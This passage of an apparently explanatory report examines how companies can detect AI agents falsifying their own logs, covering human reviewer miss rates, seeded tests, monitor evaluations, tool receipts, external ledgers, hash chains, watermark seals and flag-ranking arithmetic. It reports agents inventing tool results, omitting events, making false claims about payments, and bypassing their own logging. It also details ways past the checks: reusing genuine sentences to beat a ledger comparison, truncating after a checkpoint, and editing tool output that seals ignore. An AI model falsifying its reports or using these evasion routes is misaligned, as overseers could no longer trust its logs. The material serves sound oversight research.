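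Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured something similar with coding agents. They had 36 people each complete six small Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

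Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a company can't use its reviewers' confidence to decide which verdicts to check again.

Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so rarity does not explain these misses. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the silent defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defects they found, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review would catch more.

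A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11, across six people, when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after seeing a visible failure than before. If the short-lived effect is real, a true flag would make a reviewer more careful with the next log, and a run of false flags would wear that care away.

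Detection rose from 28 percent in the first round of three tasks to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three solutions. The effects of this feedback and of practice can't be separated in this study, but any fatigue over the six tasks was evidently too small to outweigh them.

Reading the agent's log may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When shown a detailed display of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

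According to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers take similar shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. A log reviewer who accepts an AI summary of a flagged run takes the same kind of shortcut. If the summary leaves out the false entry, the reviewer has no reason to be more careful before dismissing that run than any other.

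### From 90 flagged logs to 29 caught

An audit catches a falsified log only if the detector flags it, a reviewer opens the flag and the reviewer recognizes the fault. Let *d* be the detection rate, *r* the share of flags that reviewers reach and *h* the share of true flags that they recognize. If reviewers take flags in random order, the share of falsified logs that the audit catches is

*d* × *r* × *h*

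Suppose the company's reviewers have time to open 500 of the 1,089 weekly flags and, like the radiologists in the clinic, recognize 70 percent of the true ones they open. The detector flags 90 of the 100 falsified logs. Reviewers open about 41 of these and recognize 29, so the audit catches 29 percent of the falsified logs.

The reviewers will also confirm some false flags. If they confirm 5 percent of the 459 they open, they will report 23 sound logs as falsified alongside the 29 real cases.

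When reviewers don't have time to check every alert, they may catch fewer faults with a detector that flags more of them. The next table uses the three detector settings from the earlier cost comparison, still with 500 reviews a week and a 70 percent recognition rate.

| Setting | Flags | True flags | True flags opened | Falsified logs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 160 | 60 | 60 | 42 |
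| Current | 1,089 | 90 | 41 | 29 |
| Lower threshold | 3,096 | 99 | 16 | 11 |

The real differences would probably be larger, because reviewers would not recognize 70 percent of true flags at every setting. True flags make up 38 percent of the queue at the strict setting and 3 percent at the lower threshold, so the low-prevalence effect would be weakest at the strict setting, where reviewers already catch the most.

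If reviewers at the current setting started with the highest-scoring flags instead of working in random order, they would open the 160 strict flags first and then 340 of the others. They would reach about 71 true flags and catch 50 of them.

The reviewers could instead try to read all 1,089 flags by cutting the time spent on each from 15 minutes to 7. They would then catch more than 29 falsified logs if they recognized at least 33 percent of the true flags. Whether they could depends on the type of fault, since missing events take the longest to confirm.

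These results depend on the 70 percent figure, which comes from radiologists. At the 39 percent that Dissanayake and colleagues measured for silent defects, the audit would catch 16 falsified logs. Their participants had no flag to warn them, so reviewers of flagged logs may do better, but the company would have to test its own reviewers to find out.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, an organization slips known faults into its reviewers' normal queue and counts how many they find. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. When a screener detects the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictitious. A screener's hit rate is the share of projected threats they find. Screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they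 resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

The hit rate measures how well screeners find the projected images, which may be easier to spot than real threats. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the hit rate was 88 percent. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images and estimated that 34 percent of all projected images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Seeded logs could have similar giveaways, such as timestamps that do not fit the rest of the run.

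A reviewer's hit rate, like a detector's detection rate, means little without a false-alarm rate. The company therefore needs to seed sound logs, like the 50 normal mammograms in the study by Evans and colleagues, as well as faulty ones. It needs a fair number of both, because if reviewers find 70 percent of 50 seeded faults, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points in either direction.

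Adding known faults to the review queue makes faults more common there, which can improve reviewers' performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of 250 ordinary trials. About half of the students also got 50 extra trials scattered among the ordinary ones, each with a known T and feedback. The others got 50 extra trials in a block, with feedback and a T in half of them. Both methods helped students find more real targets without raising more false alarms.

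In a later experiment, people searched for two letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If this carries over to logs, planting examples of invented test results would do little to help reviewers notice omitted steps. Becker and colleagues also found that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback alone.

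Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they added enough extra targets to raise prevalence from 4 to 44 percent. They compared this with having two people read every image, which had the same workload. With the extra targets, observers found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, mostly because they had become more willing to say "yes". There was no convincing gain in sensitivity.

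The tests would replace some of the company's real reviews. If 50 of its 500 weekly reviews were seeded faults, reviewers would open 37 true flags from real logs instead of 41. Real and seeded faults together would make up about 17 percent of what they read, roughly twice the usual share. To keep catching 29 falsified logs, reviewers would have to recognize 78 percent of the real true flags instead of 70 percent.

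A test that raises apparent prevalence this much no longer measures how reviewers perform without it. Adding a few falsified logs each week gives a better measurement. If the company added ten a week to the logs the detector checks, about nine would be flagged, and the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 8.3 to 9 percent. After ten weeks, the company could use the 100 seeded logs to estimate how many falsified logs get past both the detector and the reviewers.

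People behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), draws on observations of 26 covert tests in which staff tried to carry guns and simulated bombs through airport checkpoints. GAO found that in some tests run by local airport staff, the coordinator stood at the checkpoint, which may have warned the screeners. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing emails, notes that people who know an experiment is about phishing become more suspicious and read more analytically. Log reviewers who expect planted faults may likewise search harder than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

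### Untested reviewers behind AI monitors

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, report that the organization inserted failures of varying severity into real agent logs to measure what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI missed. As of November 2026, they knew of no published test of this kind for the human reviewers behind the monitors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

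Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. In the company's example, this end-to-end miss rate is 71 percent. They cite as a precedent the US rules that require clinical laboratories to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. They also want companies to test the people who approve major decisions by submitting flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many they reject.

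*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains why the published figures are not enough. Offline monitoring means checking agents' actions after they have happened. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to show the harm a misaligned agent might do, but not how many of these attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but employees may notice only obvious misbehavior.

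GovAI asks companies to disclose four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of the share of attacks that people catch. In the running example, the company monitors all its logs, 41 percent of falsified logs reach a reviewer, and reviewers recognize 70 percent of those, which again gives 29 percent. If the company monitored only half of its logs and nothing else changed, the estimate would be about 14 percent. The second and third figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, so GovAI also asks companies to make them realistic. An agent that wanted to hide a falsification would probably make it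 subtler than one written to be obvious, so a test with obvious attacks would overstate what monitors and reviewers can catch.

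## What reduces false alarms, and at what price

The odds that a flag is correct are *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / *f*, where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. At the company with 100,000 logs a week, *d* is already 90 percent, so large gains require reducing *f* or applying the detector where *b* is higher. Each way of doing this has a drawback, usually missed faults, delay or an extra record to keep.

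### Comparing claims with tool records

A judge model that reads "14 pending items" may have to estimate whether the number is right, but a program with access to the tool's result can compare it with the 10 items the tool returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that makes such comparisons while an agent is running. The software that runs the tools writes a receipt for each call, containing the tool's name, the number of results, extracted facts such as senders or prices, and checksums of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the language model does not have, so the model cannot forge one.

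Basu tested the system on 1,800 agent responses, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. It detected 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6 percent of wrong counts, and 91.3 percent of claims that a search had found nothing when it had returned results. Checking a response took less than 15 milliseconds.

Many claims can't be compared with any field in a receipt. If an agent says that Alice seems worried about a deadline, a receipt can show that Alice's emails exist, but not that she is worried. Basu therefore has the model label each claim as a tool result, an inference or another type. Depending on the model, about 8 to 15 percent of responses lacked these labels, and the system treats such responses as having no evidence. If the company counted each of them as a flag, even the 8 percent rate would produce about 8,000 flags a week instead of 1,089. It could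 avoid this by using only the comparisons that work without labels, which cover invented calls, wrong counts and false claims of finding nothing.

The main drawback of an exact check is its limited coverage. Suppose half of the company's 100 weekly falsifications can be checked against receipts, and the check catches 90 percent of that half with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. It raises 45 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 82 percent, but misses 55 falsified logs. Reviewers could examine these flags first and then the detector's.

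How many claims an auditor can check depends on what the tools store. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which an auditor could have checked against a payment ledger. The agents also made 70 false claims about product transfers. The inventory tools showed only current stock, and snapshots from before and after the supposed transfer clearly settled only 4 of these claims.

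A receipt also preserves a tool's misleading output, such as "Found 50 invoices" when the database holds 212. The company can check the tools themselves for this problem. *Who Verifies the Tools?* tested a fixed program on 40 tool outputs written to hide such a limit and 40 written to disclose it. The program flagged all of the first group and none of the second. It was built to look for the disclosures used in the test, so checking unfamiliar tools would be harder.

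### A record kept outside the harness

These comparisons fail if the tool record has gaps. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, included a test that deleted every tool call from the records of 48 runs. A check for required tools flagged only the 24 runs whose tasks required particular tools. Comparing each record with a second one, made as each tool finished, flagged all 48. But both records came from the same process, so a call missing from both would go undetected.

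Dai and colleagues went further and kept a second record outside the harness. This ledger stores which processes start, which files change, and all messages between the harness and the model. An event recorded only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and a log entry with no match in the ledger was invented or altered. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps such a record.

They fixed the rules for comparing ledger and log before collecting 84 new runs. They then made 66 alterations to copies of the logs, and the comparison found 64 of them. It flagged none of the 84 original logs for an invented or altered entry, and none of another 56 collected later. By the rule of three, with no false alarms on 140 logs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.1 percent, or some 2,100 false flags a week at the company.

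The search for omissions did flag 15 of the 84 originals, all correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. A software defect caused these gaps, so an auditor looking for falsification would still have to dismiss the flags. An exact comparison establishes whether the records differ, but the auditor has to investigate the cause.

The comparison needs exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. In an earlier test, with the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, it flagged 37 of 115 sound logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger of messages does not contain it. After the researchers added exemptions, only one flag remained. A judge model's errors are rarely so easy to remove. But each exemption can also let false entries go undetected, and the comparison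 now misses changes to the final tool output.

Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. It failed in 65 attempts with newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger message support only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 sound logs from one harness, where the original rule had flagged none.

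The ledger takes up about one to three times as much storage as the logs it checks. It also shows only that the agent made a statement, not that the statement is true. If an agent falsely reports that the tests passed, the same sentence appears in both the ledger and the log, and the auditor still has to compare it with the test results.

The service an agent calls can keep the second record instead. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt of what it received and publish it in encrypted form, so that the agent's owner doesn't have to trust the agent or the company running it. This covers only services that agree to take part.

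Even two records can't always explain why they differ. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an invented case in which a firm's agent log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have bypassed its own logging, a log entry may have gone missing, or a person may have sent the extra email from the same account. Zhao and colleagues call such a case undecidable and have the auditor name the record that would settle it, here one showing which program sent the email. This avoids a false accusation but leaves the flag unresolved.

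Zhao and colleagues also prove that an auditor who reads only the agent's own log cannot rule out a missing event. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In a second case, it also sends an unapproved email but doesn't log it. The logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log gives the same verdict in both cases, and a definite verdict would be wrong in one of them. Signing the log does not help, because the signature is valid in both cases.

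### A three-entry hash chain

Signatures and hash chains protect a log against changes made after the run. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, which almost always changes if the text does. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous hash. The table uses a toy hash simple enough to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds 101 times the entry's position, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

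| Position | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran 225 tests | 000 | 326 |
| 2 | 3 tests failed | 326 | 267 |
| 3 | Reported 3 failures | 267 | 185 |

Suppose somebody later changes the second entry to "0 tests failed". Its hash should now be 264, but the log has 267. If they correct that hash too, the third entry's hash is wrong, because it should now be 074 instead of 185. Deleting the second entry leaves a gap in the numbering, and the third entry's hash should then be 368.

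An editor who recalculates every later hash gets a valid chain that ends in 074. The change can be detected only if someone outside the editor's control has kept the original final hash, 185. The end of the log is especially vulnerable, because deleting the last entry leaves a shorter, still valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents in biology, therefore recommends storing both the final hash and the number of entries somewhere else. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the last entry often holds the verdict on the whole run, which makes it the most attractive entry to change.

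Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible values instead of 1,000, so an accidental match is practically impossible. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) adds a secret key to the calculation, so someone who alters the log cannot rebuild the chain without the key. The system also saves a checkpoint of the log's length in each round of the agent's loop. Somebody could still cut off entries made since the last checkpoint.

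An intact chain always verifies, so its false-alarm rate is close to zero. The remaining false alarms come from software faults. *enclawed* (2026), which describes a security layer for AI assistants, warns that if two parts of a program write at once, both entries can link to the same predecessor and break the chain without any tampering. It prevents this by queuing all writes. Erasing personal data could also break a chain, but *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by calculating the hashes from checksums of the content instead of the stored content, so a company can erase the text and still verify the chain.

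A chain does not detect entries that are falsified or left out during the run. If the agent had reported 0 failures from the start, the final hash would be 182 and the chain would verify. If the harness had never recorded the failed tests, the other two entries would also form a valid chain. In the precision formula, *d* is nearly 1 and *f* nearly 0 for later edits, but *d* is 0 for all other falsification. If somebody had edited 5 of the company's 100 falsified logs after the run, a chain with an outside copy of the final hash would expose only those 5.

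### Finding the edited part of an exported log

Logs often lose their signatures when people export them to a public dataset or copy them into another program. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the protection into the agent's visible actions instead. While a coding agent works, the software inserts extra read-only actions, called seals, such as listing a directory. A secret key and the preceding part of the log determine which of twelve types of seal comes next. An auditor with the key recalculates the sequence, and a wrong seal shows roughly where somebody changed the log.

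A changed segment still matches its seal by chance about one time in 12, so the software adds a group seal for every two segments and a final seal for the end of the run. A log with four protected segments gets four ordinary seals, two group seals and a final one. A changed segment matches both its own seal and its group seal about one time in 144.

In tests across combinations of three coding agents and three models, TrajMark detected 95.5 to 100 percent of single changes. When Zeng and colleagues randomly deleted half of the visible actions, the lowest detection rate was 84.8 percent, for the agent OpenHands. Many OpenHands runs had no final seal, and a deletion could remove both an action and the seal that protected it.

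The seals are less precise about location. TrajMark reported a region that included the change for 95.8 percent of single changes, and the median region was 15 actions long. The logs averaged about 41 actions, so a reviewer would typically have to read more than a third of the log.

These figures do not include a false-alarm rate. Zeng and colleagues counted only alarms that were absent from the unaltered copy of the same log, so seals that had failed for innocent reasons did not affect the results. An auditor who has only the exported log cannot subtract the alarms caused by such failures. To calculate precision, the company would first have to measure how often its own unaltered logs fail the check.

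TrajMark also protects only the kinds of action in each log, their order, whether they succeeded, and some file names. It ignores the text that tools return, so somebody could change "3 tests failed" to "0 tests failed" in a test's output without breaking any seal, as long as they left the recorded status unchanged.

The seals added about seven actions, or 22 percent, per SWE-agent run. They had no clear effect on the agents' work, which passed the tests in 26.9 percent of tasks with TrajMark and 26.3 percent without it. Zeng and colleagues themselves recommend signed or hash-chained logs wherever the signatures survive.

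### A second automated pass

Suppose the company sends its 1,089 weekly flags to a second model, which confirms 90 percent of true flags and 10 percent of false ones. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it confirms 81 true flags and about 100 false ones. Precision rises from 8.3 to about 45 percent, and review time falls from 272 hours a week to 45. The detection rate also falls, from 90 to 81 percent, because the second model rejects nine falsified logs that the detector had caught.

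The second pass multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. If the two models share errors and half of the false flags get through, the factor is only 1.8. About 500 false flags then remain alongside the 81 true ones, so precision is 14 percent and reviewers would need 145 hours a week.

At $15 per review, an independent second pass saves about $13,600 a week but loses nine falsified logs, so it saves roughly $1,500 for each one lost. With shared errors, it saves about $850 for each. If catching a falsified log is worth more than the savings per lost log, and the company can hire enough reviewers, people should read all the flags.

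If the company cannot hire more reviewers, a second pass increases the share of falsified logs that people catch, even though the software flags fewer of them. If reviewers have time for 500 reviews a week and recognize 70 percent of true flags, they catch 29 falsified logs a week without a second pass. With an independent second pass, they can open every remaining flag and catch 57. If the two passes share some errors, reviewers still catch about 49.

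It is still difficult to make the two judges' errors independent. Using a model from another company helps only partly, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Describing known mistakes in the second judge's prompt also helps, as it did when GPT-5.4 rechecked its own records of developers' complaints. Giving the second judge different evidence may help more. If the first judge sees only the chat and the second also sees the tool receipts, a missing file edit won't necessarily mislead both.

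### Requiring the auditor to cite evidence

An audit can also require the model to support each flag with evidence that a program can check. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such an auditor as part of a defense for energy forecasting systems. It searches the logs of power-grid equipment for cyberattacks rather than for false reporting by AI agents. Claude Code reads the logs and must cite a timestamp, a device and a log line for every flag. A program discards any flag whose citation does not match the log.

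The researchers tested four auditors on 30 days of simulated grid logs, divided into 18 periods with an attack and 180 without.

| Auditor | Attacks found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 11 | 8 | 57.9% |
| Model, single pass | 13 | 16 | 44.8% |
| Model with a plan, no examples | 9 | 12 | 42.9% |
| Model with a plan, examples and evidence check | 14 | 5 | 73.7% |

The last auditor found 77.8 percent of the attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 2.8 percent. Shi and colleagues added the examples and the evidence check together, so the test does not show how much each contributed. The high precision also depends on the base rate in the test, where 9 percent of periods contained an attack. At the company's base rate of 0.1 percent, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 2.7 percent.

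Shi and colleagues then damaged the logs. When they removed a tenth of the lines, detection fell to 74.1 percent and false alarms rose to 3.1 percent. Random errors in a tenth of the text raised false alarms to 3.5 percent. At the company, that would mean about 700 more false flags a week than with intact logs. Cutting off a quarter of each log lowered detection to 66.7 percent but reduced false alarms slightly, to 2.4 percent.

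The auditor declined to give a verdict on 4.8 percent of intact logs and 17.4 percent of shortened ones. Declining is sensible when evidence is missing, but people then have to judge those logs. At the company, the lower rate would leave 4,800 logs a week without a verdict, more than four times the number its detector flags now.

The program discarded flags without valid citations, so every flag that survived the evidence check had one, even on damaged logs. A valid citation shows only that the cited line exists, and the model may have misinterpreted it. The check also works better for false entries than for omissions, since a missing test run has no line to cite. In these tests, the auditor drafted a plan and waited for a person to approve it. If each approval took one minute, the company would spend almost 1,700 hours a week approving plans for 100,000 logs, far more than the 272 hours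 its reviewers need for all the flags.

### Waiting for repeated flags

A single false flag on an agent is common, but several in a short time are less likely to be chance. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) applied this idea to computer users, calculating how long a security team should wait after an alarm before acting against one. The optimal policy is hard to put into practice, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" policy, which did better in simulations than common policies such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

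The fixed-number rule, under which the company investigates an agent once it has collected a certain number of flags in a week, is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the company has 2,000 agents that each produce 50 logs a week. Ten of them falsify 10 logs each, and the rest falsify none. The detector still has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and its errors are independent.

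| Flags required | Honest agents investigated | Falsifying agents investigated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 178 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 27 | 10 | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 76% |

Precision here is the share of investigated agents that falsify logs. Raising it delays the investigation. One of the ten agents gets its fourth flag after about three days, when it has already falsified about four logs. If the first of those logs concealed a faulty release, the investigation comes too late, so the company should still act on a single flag where the possible harm is great.

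The rule also depends on a few agents doing most of the falsification. If 100 different agents each falsified one log a week, a four-flag rule would lead the company to investigate only about one of them. Counting flags over a longer period helps, because over ten weeks such an agent averages 14 flags and an honest one averages 5, but by then the dishonest agent has falsified ten logs.

Clustered errors weaken the rule further. Suppose 40 of the honest agents do unusual work on which the detector's false-alarm rate is 10 percent. About 30 of them would collect four flags in a week, and precision would fall from 76 to about 23 percent. Pathak and Jain found this problem in a system that restricts an agent further as its violations add up and finally isolates it. They calculated that if errors were independent, the chance of wrongly isolating an agent was at most 3.08 percent. In 10,000 simulations,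 correlated errors pushed the true figure above that limit 15.6 percent of the time. The company can reduce the problem by comparing each agent with others that do similar work.

### Choosing which flags to review

When reviewers can open only 500 of 1,089 flags, they can find more true ones by starting with the deployments where faults are most common. Suppose one group of agents produces 10,000 of the weekly logs, 80 of them falsified, and the rest produce 90,000 logs, 20 of them falsified. The same detector has a precision of 42 percent on the first group and 2 percent on the second. If reviewers open all 171 flags from the first group and then 329 from the second, they find about 78 true flags, compared with 41 if they open flags in random order.

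The most common faults may not be the most harmful. Suppose catching a falsification is worth $200 in the first group and $5,000 in the second. A flag is then worth $84 on average in the first group and $98 in the second, so a ranking by expected harm puts the second group first. Reviewers who spent all their time on the second group would find only ten true flags, but these would be worth about $49,000, compared with about $46,600 for the 78 true flags from the other plan.

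This small advantage could easily disappear in practice. People recognize fewer faults when faults are rare, and under the harm-based plan only 2 percent of the flags would be correct. The dollar values and base rates are also rough estimates. A sensible company would probably mix the two plans, for instance by giving flags from the second group to its most experienced reviewers.

A company can also respond more strictly to the same suspicion when the stakes are higher. Pathak and Jain's system blocks high-risk operations, such as those involving the personal data of EU citizens, unless it can verify them. When the researchers forged records, this rule reduced the share of forgeries that got through from 18.4 to 1.3 percent, but it also reduced the service's availability by 8.2 percent. For omitted records, the rule reduced availability by 11.5 percent, yet 7.7 percent of omissions escaped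 detection with or without it.

Auditing some agents more closely leaves less attention for the rest, and the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in lightly monitored traffic. An auditor who ranks deployments by past findings may never discover that the ranking is wrong.

### Random audits of unflagged logs

If a share *b* of the unflagged logs is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty log in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*. The table gives the sample size needed, assuming that reviewers recognize every fault and spend 15 minutes on each log.

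| Share of faulty logs | Sample for a 50% chance | Sample for a 95% chance | Hours for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,900 | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.1% | 690 | 3,000 | 750 |
| 0.3% | 230 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1% | 69 | 300 | 75 |

At a base rate of 0.1 percent, reviewers need to read about 3,000 logs to be likely to find at least one fault. To estimate how common faults are to within 0.05 percentage points, the company would need a sample of about 15,000 logs.

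In the running example, only 10 of the 98,911 unflagged logs are faulty, which is close to the first row. If reviewers spent 50 of their 500 weekly reviews on random unflagged logs, they would read 2,600 of them in a year and have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one faulty log. They would also catch about three fewer falsified logs every week, because they would review fewer flagged logs.

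The sample is much more useful if the detector always misses some kind of fault. In the earlier example, 300 more logs a week have an omission that the detector never flags. About 0.3 percent of unflagged logs are then faulty, and with 50 reviews a week the company has a 95 percent chance of finding one within 19 weeks. If reviewers recognize only 70 percent of the faults, reaching the same chance takes about 27 weeks. One confirmed case shows that the detector misses this kind of omission, and the company can then write a check for it. Seeded tests are quicker, but they reveal only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

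Random audits also produce false alarms. If reviewers wrongly call 1 percent of sound logs faulty, they will report 26 false cases in a year of 2,600 reviews, compared with about eight real ones if the detector has this blind spot and at most one if it does not. A second person should therefore check every reported fault, which adds little work because only a few dozen logs a year need a second reading.
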